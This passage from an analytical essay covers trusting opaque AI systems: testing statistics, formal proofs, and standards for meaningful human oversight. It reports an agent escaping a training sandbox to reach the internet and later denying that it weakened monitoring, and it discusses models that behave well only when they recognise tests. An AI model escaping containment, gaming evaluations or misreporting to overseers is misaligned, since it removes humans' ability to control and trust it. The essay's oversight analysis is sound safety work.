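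Durán argues that nobody should believe such a network's verdicts, because it has no connection with anything researchers know about the causes of crime. The biologist Carl Bergstrom and the information scientist Jevin West suggested a simpler explanation, that the non-criminals in the photographs tended to be smiling.

This example shows that computational reliabilism still requires some understanding. People do not have to understand the network, but they must understand its subject well enough to doubt an impressive score. This is easier for faces and crime, which people know a good deal about, than for subjects where researchers use a network because they have no good theory.

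### Medicine without mechanisms

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that doctors have always relied on treatments they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than fifty years, though its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they had good evidence that the drug helped.

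Doctors have sometimes harmed patients by acting on plausible but mistaken explanations. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. Another plausible theory led researchers to give high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more people in the treated group than in the comparison group were developing cancer and dying. London concludes that where theories are this unreliable, preferring an explainable model to a more accurate one can lead to avoidable deaths.

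He thinks regulators should approve a high-scoring model only for the tasks on which people have tested it, just as they approve a drug for particular conditions. One well-known network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital could use the network to predict who would die under its existing practices, but if it used the network to decide who needed intensive care, it might send asthmatic patients home.

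In Woodward's terms, the network could predict but could not be used to answer a what-if question about a change in treatment. Doctors can answer such questions about lithium without knowing its mechanism, because randomised trials compare patients who get the drug with patients who do not. London's examples therefore support trusting opaque treatments that researchers have tested by intervention. They give less support to trusting a model checked only against old records. Even an accurate model may not improve care, because doctors may misread or ignore a result they cannot interpret.

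Sometimes a trial makes it unnecessary to trust the model. In early 2020, researchers using software from BenevolentAI identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Large trials later found that it reduced deaths. Doctors who prescribe it rely on those trials and don't need to know how the software found the drug.

### Rare errors that are too bad to ignore

In a 2020 talk, Humphreys objected that counting successes leaves out how bad the failures are. Suppose police use a program with an excellent record to identify suspects from pictures of their faces, and it identifies an innocent person as the criminal. One mistake in 10,000 cases hardly changes the program's error rate, but Humphreys thought it could still be serious enough for people to stop treating the program as a source of knowledge.

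Part of his point is that a more accurate program can do more harm. Suppose one program fails in 20 of every 1,000 cases by finding no match, and another fails in only one, by accusing an innocent person. The second program is more accurate, at 99.9 per cent against 98. But if a false accusation is 100 times as bad as a missed match, its errors do five times as much harm.

A single error can also be evidence about how the program works. A careful person might confuse two brothers, but a program that confuses a young woman with an old man is probably responding to something other than their faces. Its earlier successes may have depended on the same thing.

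Even a very low error rate can produce many false accusations. If a program wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000, a search through a million faces will turn up about ten innocent people. Durán points out that forensic experts usually have other evidence, such as DNA, to catch these mistakes. A false accusation is more likely when the program's match is the main evidence.

He accepts that Humphreys' challenge is a serious one and replies by considering different causes of error:

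- **Bad luck.** A random fault can make a good program fail once. Durán suggests running it again under similar conditions. If the same error comes back, the program probably has a systematic fault, and otherwise people may go on trusting it.
- **Changed conditions.** A program that worked on bare faces may fail on people in surgical masks. People should then suspend their trust until the masks come off or somebody adapts the program.
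- **The wrong evidence.** People may have trusted a program because of a measure that does not show what they thought, as with the criminal faces. They should adopt a better measure when one becomes available.
- **Missing evidence.** An American system called NarxCare flagged a patient as a possible drug abuser because it had counted her pets' prescriptions as hers. Nobody had thought to test for this, so Durán relies on doctors and other experts to question important results.

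The rerun test does not work well for many AI systems. A program without randomness makes the same error every time, so the test exposes it. But language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model makes a terrible error once in 1,000 runs, a second run will almost certainly look fine, and under Durán's test the error would count as bad luck. It would take about 3,000 reruns to be 95 per cent sure of seeing it again. If a million users each ran the model once, the error would happen about 1,000 times.

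Suspending trust when conditions change is more sensible, since it amounts to keeping a system within its safe operating range. But somebody has to know which changes matter. A mask is easy to see, but if a tumour detector depends on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images, nobody may realise that replacing the scanner matters.

The last two remedies mostly help after somebody has found the problem. Durán concedes that his conditions probably will not cover every case. He is right that Humphreys' standard could rule out almost any method, since all methods sometimes fail badly. His example is baricitinib, which can make some viral infections more likely in people with weak immune systems. That is a reason to be careful with those patients, but he sees no reason to reject the software's other findings.

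Durán's reply is therefore a reasonable guide to when people may go on believing a program's results, but it doesn't settle whether police should arrest someone because of them. Durán and Jongsma (2021) make this distinction in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, using the example of an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. Two doctors may both trust the prediction, but one may give antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Durán and Jongsma argue that a reliable result is necessary for a good decision but not sufficient.

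### Three divided by n

Humphreys' worry would matter less if testing could show that terrible errors almost never happen. Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves plausible, set this equal to 5 per cent. For small p, the answer is

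p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. After 30,000 such trials, the limit is one in 10,000. In general, the limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. A single failure raises it only to about 4.7/n, so even a terrible mistake changes the statistics little.

Engineers often want a life-critical aircraft system to fail less than once in 10⁹ hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

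*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that barely met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

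One way to avoid such long tests is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

of inputs. Testers could check the rate for each version and calculate the rest. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. To find out how often they do so in a very reliable system, testers would need the enormously long tests that they were trying to avoid. The same problem limits robustness analysis, and it would limit a scheme in which several similar AI models check one another.

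Statistical testing is still useful for less demanding targets. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that the levels of reliability people can justify scientifically are relatively modest. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but states that it can hardly ever demonstrate very high reliability.

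AI companies can run far more tests than aircraft makers. A million copies of a model could complete 3 billion hours of work in about four months. But someone or something would have to judge all that work, and any failure the judge missed would count as a success. The work would also have to resemble what people will ask the model to do.

### When a good record stops being evidence

The 3/n rule applies only if future cases come from the same mixture as the tests. Suppose a face-recognition program passes 3,000 tests on bare faces, which puts its error rate on such faces below 0.1 per cent. Later, one person in ten starts wearing a mask, and the program gets one masked face in 20 wrong. These errors alone bring the overall rate to 0.5 per cent, five times the limit calculated for bare faces.

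IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, may have had a problem of this kind. Durán reports that it did well in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched the choices of local doctors. Local doctors are not always right, but Watson's success in one country did not guarantee success in another.

A system that can recognise a test causes a worse problem, because the test changes how it behaves. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would have lengthened the cars' record without showing how much they emitted on the road.

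Suppose that an AI model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. In the others it misbehaves at its normal rate, q. Only (1 − r)n of the tests then provide any evidence, so a perfect record shows that

q < 3/((1 − r)n).

If the model recognises none of the 3,000 tests, the limit is 0.1 per cent. If it recognises 99 per cent of them, the limit rises to 10 per cent, and if it recognises them all, the tests provide no limit. Interpretability researchers have found signs that models recognise some tests, but nobody can measure the share recognised, r, well enough to use the formula with confidence.

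Drug trials don't have this weakness. Patients may feel better because they know they are in a trial, but researchers can give some of them a dummy pill and compare the groups. The drug itself acts the same way whether or not it is being tested. London's comparison with medicine is therefore weakest for the most capable models. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real work, and companies can monitor models after release. Both help, but monitoring detects some failures only after they have affected someone.

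### What a proof guarantees

A mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. Take a small program that receives two numbers, a and b, and returns the larger. A programmer might specify that the result m must satisfy

m ≥ a and m ≥ b.

If the numbers are 64 bits long, there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible pairs. That is far too many to test, but a proof needs only two cases. If a ≥ b, the program returns a, which is at least as large as both numbers. Otherwise it returns b, which is larger than a.

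Proofs about real software are too long for people to check reliably, so people use a proof assistant, a program that checks whether every step follows from the rules of logic. The part that does the checking can be quite small. A reader who trusts that part doesn't have to follow the proof, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. Mathematicians had a similar difficulty with the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The 1976 proof depended on computer calculations that no one could check by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of about 60,000 lines that a proof assistant could check. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts Gonthier's proof among the most notable results in the field.

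One of the largest proofs about software is for seL4, a kernel. A kernel is the central part of an operating system and controls what other programs can do. The proof shows that seL4's code always behaves as its specification requires, so, among other things, it will never crash. According to Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind it, the proof covers 7,500 lines of code and is 200,000 lines long. The verification took about 20 person-years.

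Testing also provides practical evidence that such proofs work. seL4's developers cite a study in which researchers spent six years of computer time looking for errors in CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof. They found no case where the latest version produced wrong code, but found such errors in every other compiler they tested. Earlier versions of CompCert had a few of these errors, in parts that the proof did not cover.

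Every proof also rests on assumptions. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. On some types of processor, the compiler no longer has to be trusted because a tool checks its output, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. People have reviewed some low-level parts by hand, such as the code that starts the kernel, but these could still contain faults. Trustworthy Systems acknowledges that no proof can remove every assumption about the physical world.

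Those assumptions can fail in ways few people expect. In 2018 researchers revealed that programs could steal secrets from many common processors by timing certain operations. A proof that describes a processor only by the results of its instructions cannot rule out a leak through their timing.

### Deciding what to prove

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* argues for proofs about code that AI models write. Such proofs would be a real gain for a team that no longer reads its own code.

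A proof can be narrow, though. If it shows only that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, the program could still give the wrong answer every time, and it might crash on a larger input.

Even a simple specification can leave out something essential. Suppose a program should return the larger of two numbers, a and b, and the specification requires only that the result, m, be at least as large as each of them. A program that ignored a and b and always returned the largest possible number would satisfy it. The programmer has to add that m must equal a or b. If an AI model writes both the program and the proof, a person still needs to understand the specification well enough to notice what is missing.

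Researchers can prove some things about neural networks too. Suppose that a network says "yes" when

y = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1

is positive. For the input (1, 1), y is 2. If each input changes by at most 0.1, y changes by at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the answer stays "yes" for every one of the infinitely many inputs in that range. Similar calculations can show that no tiny change to a picture will alter a network's label for it. In large networks the possible errors usually build up from layer to layer until the guarantee is too weak to be useful. And it only ever guarantees that the label stays the same, which is no comfort if the label was wrong to begin with.

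Acceptable behavior is much harder to specify for an AI agent than for a kernel. A kernel's specification refers to things such as memory addresses and permissions, which have exact definitions. A rule like "Do not mislead the user" is harder to define because even a true statement can mislead, depending on what the user already believes. Even if philosophers agreed on a definition, someone would still have to express it in terms of the network's inputs, weights and outputs.

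People can often prove something useful about the system around an agent instead. With a kernel like seL4, they can prove that a program without permission to change a certain file will never change it, whatever the program does. A company could protect its monitoring settings from an agent this way without understanding the agent. But some agents need access to the monitoring code because their job is to maintain it. The company would then have to prove that their changes never weaken the monitoring, which would require an exact definition of "weaken".

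## What must a human overseer understand to be in control?

Where tests and proofs are not enough, companies and lawmakers usually put a person in charge. OpenAI had staff on watch on 20 September 2026, when a model in training reached the public internet. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent was working in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and used a gap in the network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

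Someone knew within 15 minutes that something was wrong, but the run continued for more than two hours. Whether that counts as control depends on the standard used.

### Three standards for human control

Tracking and tracing, the two conditions that Ratti adapted for science, come from a 2018 account by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven of when people have "meaningful human control" over a machine that acts by itself, such as an autonomous weapon. Tracking requires the machine to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a weapon's users want to spare civilians, it must hold its fire when a civilian comes into view. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the machine understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the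 world. That person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for the results.

On this account, a system can be under human control even when nobody is watching it. A lift door that reopens when it touches a passenger can meet both conditions, because it responds to something people care about and its engineers understand it. A clerk who approves every recommendation from a program without knowing what it tends to get wrong adds nothing to anyone's control.

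In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that overseers can reliably reduce risks only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects, which a broken stop button does not provide. Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are possible and what each would lead to. Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars all day may lose this ability because the job is too dull to hold anyone's attention. A racist who oversees university admissions in order to push some applicants down the list does not have fitting intentions.

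An overseer's power and knowledge can affect each other. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment that ended with a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. They did not necessarily know less, but overseers who feel less knowledgeable may stop trying to find out more. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers cannot keep out people with bad intentions but may encourage good intentions by making the work satisfying.

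The third standard is a legal one, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems such as programs that help employers choose between job applicants. Their makers must enable an overseer "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations of the high-risk AI system". The overseer must also be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". For face recognition and similar ways of identifying people at a distance, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

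These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys.

| | Meaningful human control | Sterz and colleagues | Article 14 |
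|---|---|---|---|
| Who must understand | At least one person in design or use | The overseer | The overseer |
| What they must understand | The system's abilities and possible effects | The risk, the possible interventions and their results | The system's relevant capacities and limits, and its output |
| Power to act | No separate condition | Required | Power to override and to stop |
| Attention | No separate condition | Required, as self-control | Awareness of over-reliance |
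| Motives | Awareness of being answerable | Intention to reduce risk | No direct condition |
| Behaviour of the system | Must respond to human reasons | No separate condition | Must allow effective oversight |

The September incident does not meet the tracking condition, because the agent did not respond to OpenAI's reasons for keeping it offline. Its overseers also seem to have lacked causal power over it, at least until someone ended the run. Article 14 would probably not apply, since the Act exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market.

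None of the standards requires anyone to know how a system works inside, so even a neural network could meet them. But they are hard to meet for a general-purpose agent, because nobody can list everything it might do with a web browser and a password. A person can understand the relevant limits of a tumour detector after a good trial, whereas it may take years of using an agent to find out which of its limits are relevant.

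Sterz and colleagues also criticise Article 14 for mixing very exact demands, such as the stop button, with very vague ones, and for leaving out the system's input. Without the input, an overseer may see that a result is wrong, as with the −86.4 °C from the weather stations, but not why. Their own standard is also vague, since it requires "sufficient" knowledge without specifying how much that is in a particular case.

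### Can people do what the rules require?

In 2022, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that most people cannot do what such policies require. People follow bad advice from a program, override good advice, and often cannot tell which is which. Green's more serious objection was that oversight rules can legitimise a system that nobody can oversee. An agency can answer complaints about a faulty program by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on a front-line worker who had little chance of catching the error, rather than on the agency or the program's makers.

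In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, when sentencing. It did so partly because judges still had discretion and would receive written warnings about the program's limits. But the formula was secret, so judges had little information for checking whether a particular score was wrong.

Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it suits the task and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public would then have a say in whether to adopt it. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but it leaves makers, standards bodies and courts to work out what counts as evidence of that.

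Some overseers do catch errors. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 on a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a fault had made a program display wrong risk scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had other information about each family, so they could form their own view. Green's objection is therefore strongest where the overseer has little information besides the program's output.

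### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An explanation might give such an overseer something to check. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this idea in four experiments with 3,800 people, published in 2021. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some could see how much weight the model gave each fact, and others saw only its estimate.

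People who could see the two-fact model's weights were better at predicting its output but no better at deciding when to follow it. Seeing the weights also made them worse at correcting its large mistakes, such as pricing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms much too high. The likely reason is that they had too much to look at, since the disadvantage disappeared when a message pointed out the odd combination of rooms. The weights accurately described how the model worked and gave people some understanding of it, but not the kind the task required.

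Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easy to follow, people relied less on wrong answers. Explanations made little difference when checking them took as much effort as solving the maze.

Language models also make oversight harder because they can write fluent explanations for wrong answers. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to rely on a model's answers, whether or not the answers were right. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources may have helped because they can lead readers to information beyond the model's own account. However, the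 experiment used factual questions with clear answers, while an overseer of agents often has to judge a plan before it is carried out.

Experienced programmers can make a similar mistake with plans. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Written descriptions of a model's activations could mislead overseers in the same way, because they too are fluent and sometimes false.

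Overseers may do better if they think about a case before they see the system's advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that people relied less on wrong advice when the system made them form their own view first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. People liked these designs less, so a company that chooses its software by user ratings will tend to drop them.

### Five hundred alarms a day

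Understanding each case is not enough if there are too many cases. Suppose that a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A first check catches 80 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. The overseer then receives

0.8 × 10 + 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 8 + 500 = 508

alarms, of which only 8 are real, or about one in 63. At two minutes each, they take 17 hours.

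In an eight-hour day the overseer can review 240 alarms. If the overseer picks them at random, about four will be real, so six of the ten harmful actions get through even if the overseer judges every alarm correctly. Improving the first check to catch all ten would barely change the workload. Reducing the share of harmless actions it flags from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent would leave 58 alarms, about one in seven of them real, and the overseer could review them all in just under two hours.

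As a system becomes safer, its alarms become harder to believe. If the agents improve until only one action a day is harmful, the overseer still gets about 500 alarms a day, but only about one in 600 is real. Nearly every day, the overseer's experience suggests that dismissing an alarm is right. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called the result "learned carelessness".

### When approval becomes a habit

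Many agents ask the user for permission before they act. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who keep getting such requests stop reading them carefully, which they call "approval fatigue". The user is usually also trying to get their own work done with the agent. To judge a request properly, they would have to keep track of the agent's plan, its earlier actions, the tools it used and the possible consequences, and an agent produces all this faster than anyone can read it.

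Mitchell and colleagues' larger claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who only approve an agent's work lose the skill to judge it. Bainbridge made the same argument about industrial plants. Mitchell and colleagues add that a company may train its next model on records of what users approved. Tired people tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If the company counts those approvals as successes, training rewards confident summaries, which make it even easier to approve without thinking.

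The first half of this argument has better support than the second. Pilots and plant operators lose skills they don't use. It is unknown whether training on approvals from tired overseers has already made agents harder to oversee, and Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential loop. Some of their evidence for lasting harm is also thin. For instance, they cite signs of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this may only show that the brain works less hard during an easier task.

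Several recommended remedies do not depend on the overseer staying alert. Companies can rotate people between tasks, enforce breaks, and choose overseers who gain nothing from an approval. They can also group related actions so that a person reviews them together, and ask the overseer only about decisions that need human judgement. Overseers can do some of the underlying work without AI to keep their skills.

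Another remedy is to plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the overseer catches. If the overseer catches 40 out of 50, their true catch rate for errors of that kind probably lies between 67 and 89 per cent. Green wanted agencies to produce this kind of evidence. The test can still overstate the share of real errors the overseer catches if those are subtler than the planted ones, and a company could misuse the results to rank its staff.

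Mitchell and colleagues doubt that better explanations would solve the problem, because explanations rely on the same attention and critical thinking that heavy use of AI wears down. The experiments partly support them, since explanations use up attention when people can't check them but save it when checking is easy.

### What is enough, short of a full explanation?

An overseer can often control a system knowing only its safe operating range, the signs that it is leaving that range, what each intervention does, and how much time there is to act.

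The safe operating range for the hospital's tumour detector might be adult patients and two types of scanner, because its trial covered only those. The overseer needs to know that nobody has tested the detector on children and that a new type of scanner takes it outside this range, but they don't need to know how it recognises a tumour.

An overseer can spot some signs of trouble without an explanation of how the system works. Suppose the detector normally flags 4 per cent of scans and the hospital makes 500 scans a week. It should flag about 20, and chance alone will rarely take the number below 11 or above 29. If it flags 35 one week, someone should find out what has changed. But the total would stay at 20 if the detector started to miss some tumours and flag as many healthy patients instead. The hospital would notice this only by checking some of the scans in another way.

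Overseers must also know what each intervention does, including when it is used at a bad moment. Halting an agent while it moves a customer database may leave half the records in the old system and half in the new, so it could be safer to block its internet access and let it finish. This is why Article 14 requires a halt "in a safe state". Facts about what each control does helped people most in the *Star Trek* experiments.

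Then there has to be enough time:

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm),

where t(harm) is how long it takes from the first sign of trouble until the damage is done. If the left side is larger, the overseer can understand everything about the system and still be too late. Better detection, quicker decisions and faster controls all shorten it, and slowing the system down lengthens the right side.

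### Stopping without understanding

An overseer who can stop a system safely may not need to know why it went wrong. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) requires a team to pause an activity flagged by monitoring unless they can show within 30 minutes that the flag is false. The team must therefore pause activity they cannot explain, even if nobody has proved that the model did anything wrong. The September run lasted about two hours longer than this rule seems to allow.

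OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for halting models, in place by November. The system connects all the research jobs in which models produce output, including those that are part of training, and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, the output also stops, so its failure cannot be mistaken for good behaviour, as missing alerts can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, presents monitoring as one of several layers of defence, along with sandboxes and alignment tests.

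The September incident shows how much such a system could help. From the first question that got through to the end of the run took about 12 + 150 = 162 minutes. If someone had decided to halt the run on acknowledging the alert, and Control Room had worked as described, it would have taken

12 + 3 + 0.6 ≈ 16 minutes.

Detecting the problem and deciding what to do would take up nearly all of that time, so shortening the 35-second halt would barely help. If the team had taken the full 30 minutes to examine the flag, the total would have been about 43 minutes.

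In the example of the 508 alarms, an overseer who stopped the agent at every alarm would interrupt harmless work 500 times a day to prevent eight harmful actions. That makes sense only if a harmful action is more than about 60 times as bad as a needless stop. It could well be for an agent that might break into another company's network, but it probably isn't for one that sorts email, and staff there would soon find a way to switch off the rule.

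A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the US Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. In September 2026, the governor of California told state officials to advance a "kill switch" for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. But Stan reports that experts doubt a switch is enough. Large models run in data centres around the world designed to keep going when one part fails, and the company may not control all of them. If a model's weights are public, anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run it.

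Even a perfect off switch cannot call back data that an agent has already sent, or replace a service that patients or passengers depend on. A person can stop a system on suspicion alone, but to restart it responsibly they need some reason to think that the same thing will not happen again. After the September incident, OpenAI said that it would not resume training that model, but a hospital or power company that relied on a system might not have that choice.

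### Judgement as a substitute for explanation

Somebody also has to decide whether to use an opaque system at all. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that experienced people can make this decision well without an explanation of how the system works. They compare an operator with an animal handler, who cannot see into a dog's mind but notices small cues about what it is doing and what it is likely to do next. An operator can become familiar with a machine in a similar way and learn the signs that it is near the limits of its abilities. Technical explanations may help operators gain this familiarity, but Wood and Rebera do not think explanations can replace it.

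Their main examples are military. A targeting program may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss something that would make a person hesitate, such as that he is bathing. They argue that no rule book could list every such circumstance, so a person with good judgement has to recognise the ones that matter.

Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a limited resource. A commander can use only so much of it before tiredness or overload leads to mistakes. They argue that by default she should not use an opaque system. She should consider one when she expects to run out of judgement without it and no subordinate or more predictable machine can take over some of the work. Even then, she can limit what she hands over. For example, she might let a system fire at incoming missiles by itself but keep every decision about human targets.

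Wood and Rebera say that people still need at least a minimal idea of how the system functions, what mistakes it might make and how severe they could be in order to set limits on its use. Someone who lacks this understanding should not use the system at all, and someone who has only a little should restrict it to a small area, a short time or a cautious set of actions. The understanding they describe is close to knowing the system's safe operating range.

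The comparison with a dog handler is less reassuring for the newest AI. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed that it deserves trust only if the environment is regular and people have had long practice with good feedback. A handler works with the same dog for years and quickly sees when they have misread it. A company may replace its AI model after a few months, and Wood and Rebera themselves note that retraining can make a model obsolete before anyone has fully reviewed it. An operator's intuitions about the old model may be wrong for the new one. Feedback is also poor if the model conceals its failures, as OpenAI's agent did when it denied having weakened the monitoring.

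The commander must also judge her own condition, and tired people are often bad at noticing how tired they are. Wood and Rebera recognise part of this problem. They propose that superiors withhold opaque systems from people who lack the honesty or self-knowledge to use them well, and they see institutional rules as a check on snap judgements. Fixed shifts and planted errors would also help, because they work even when the overseer feels fine.
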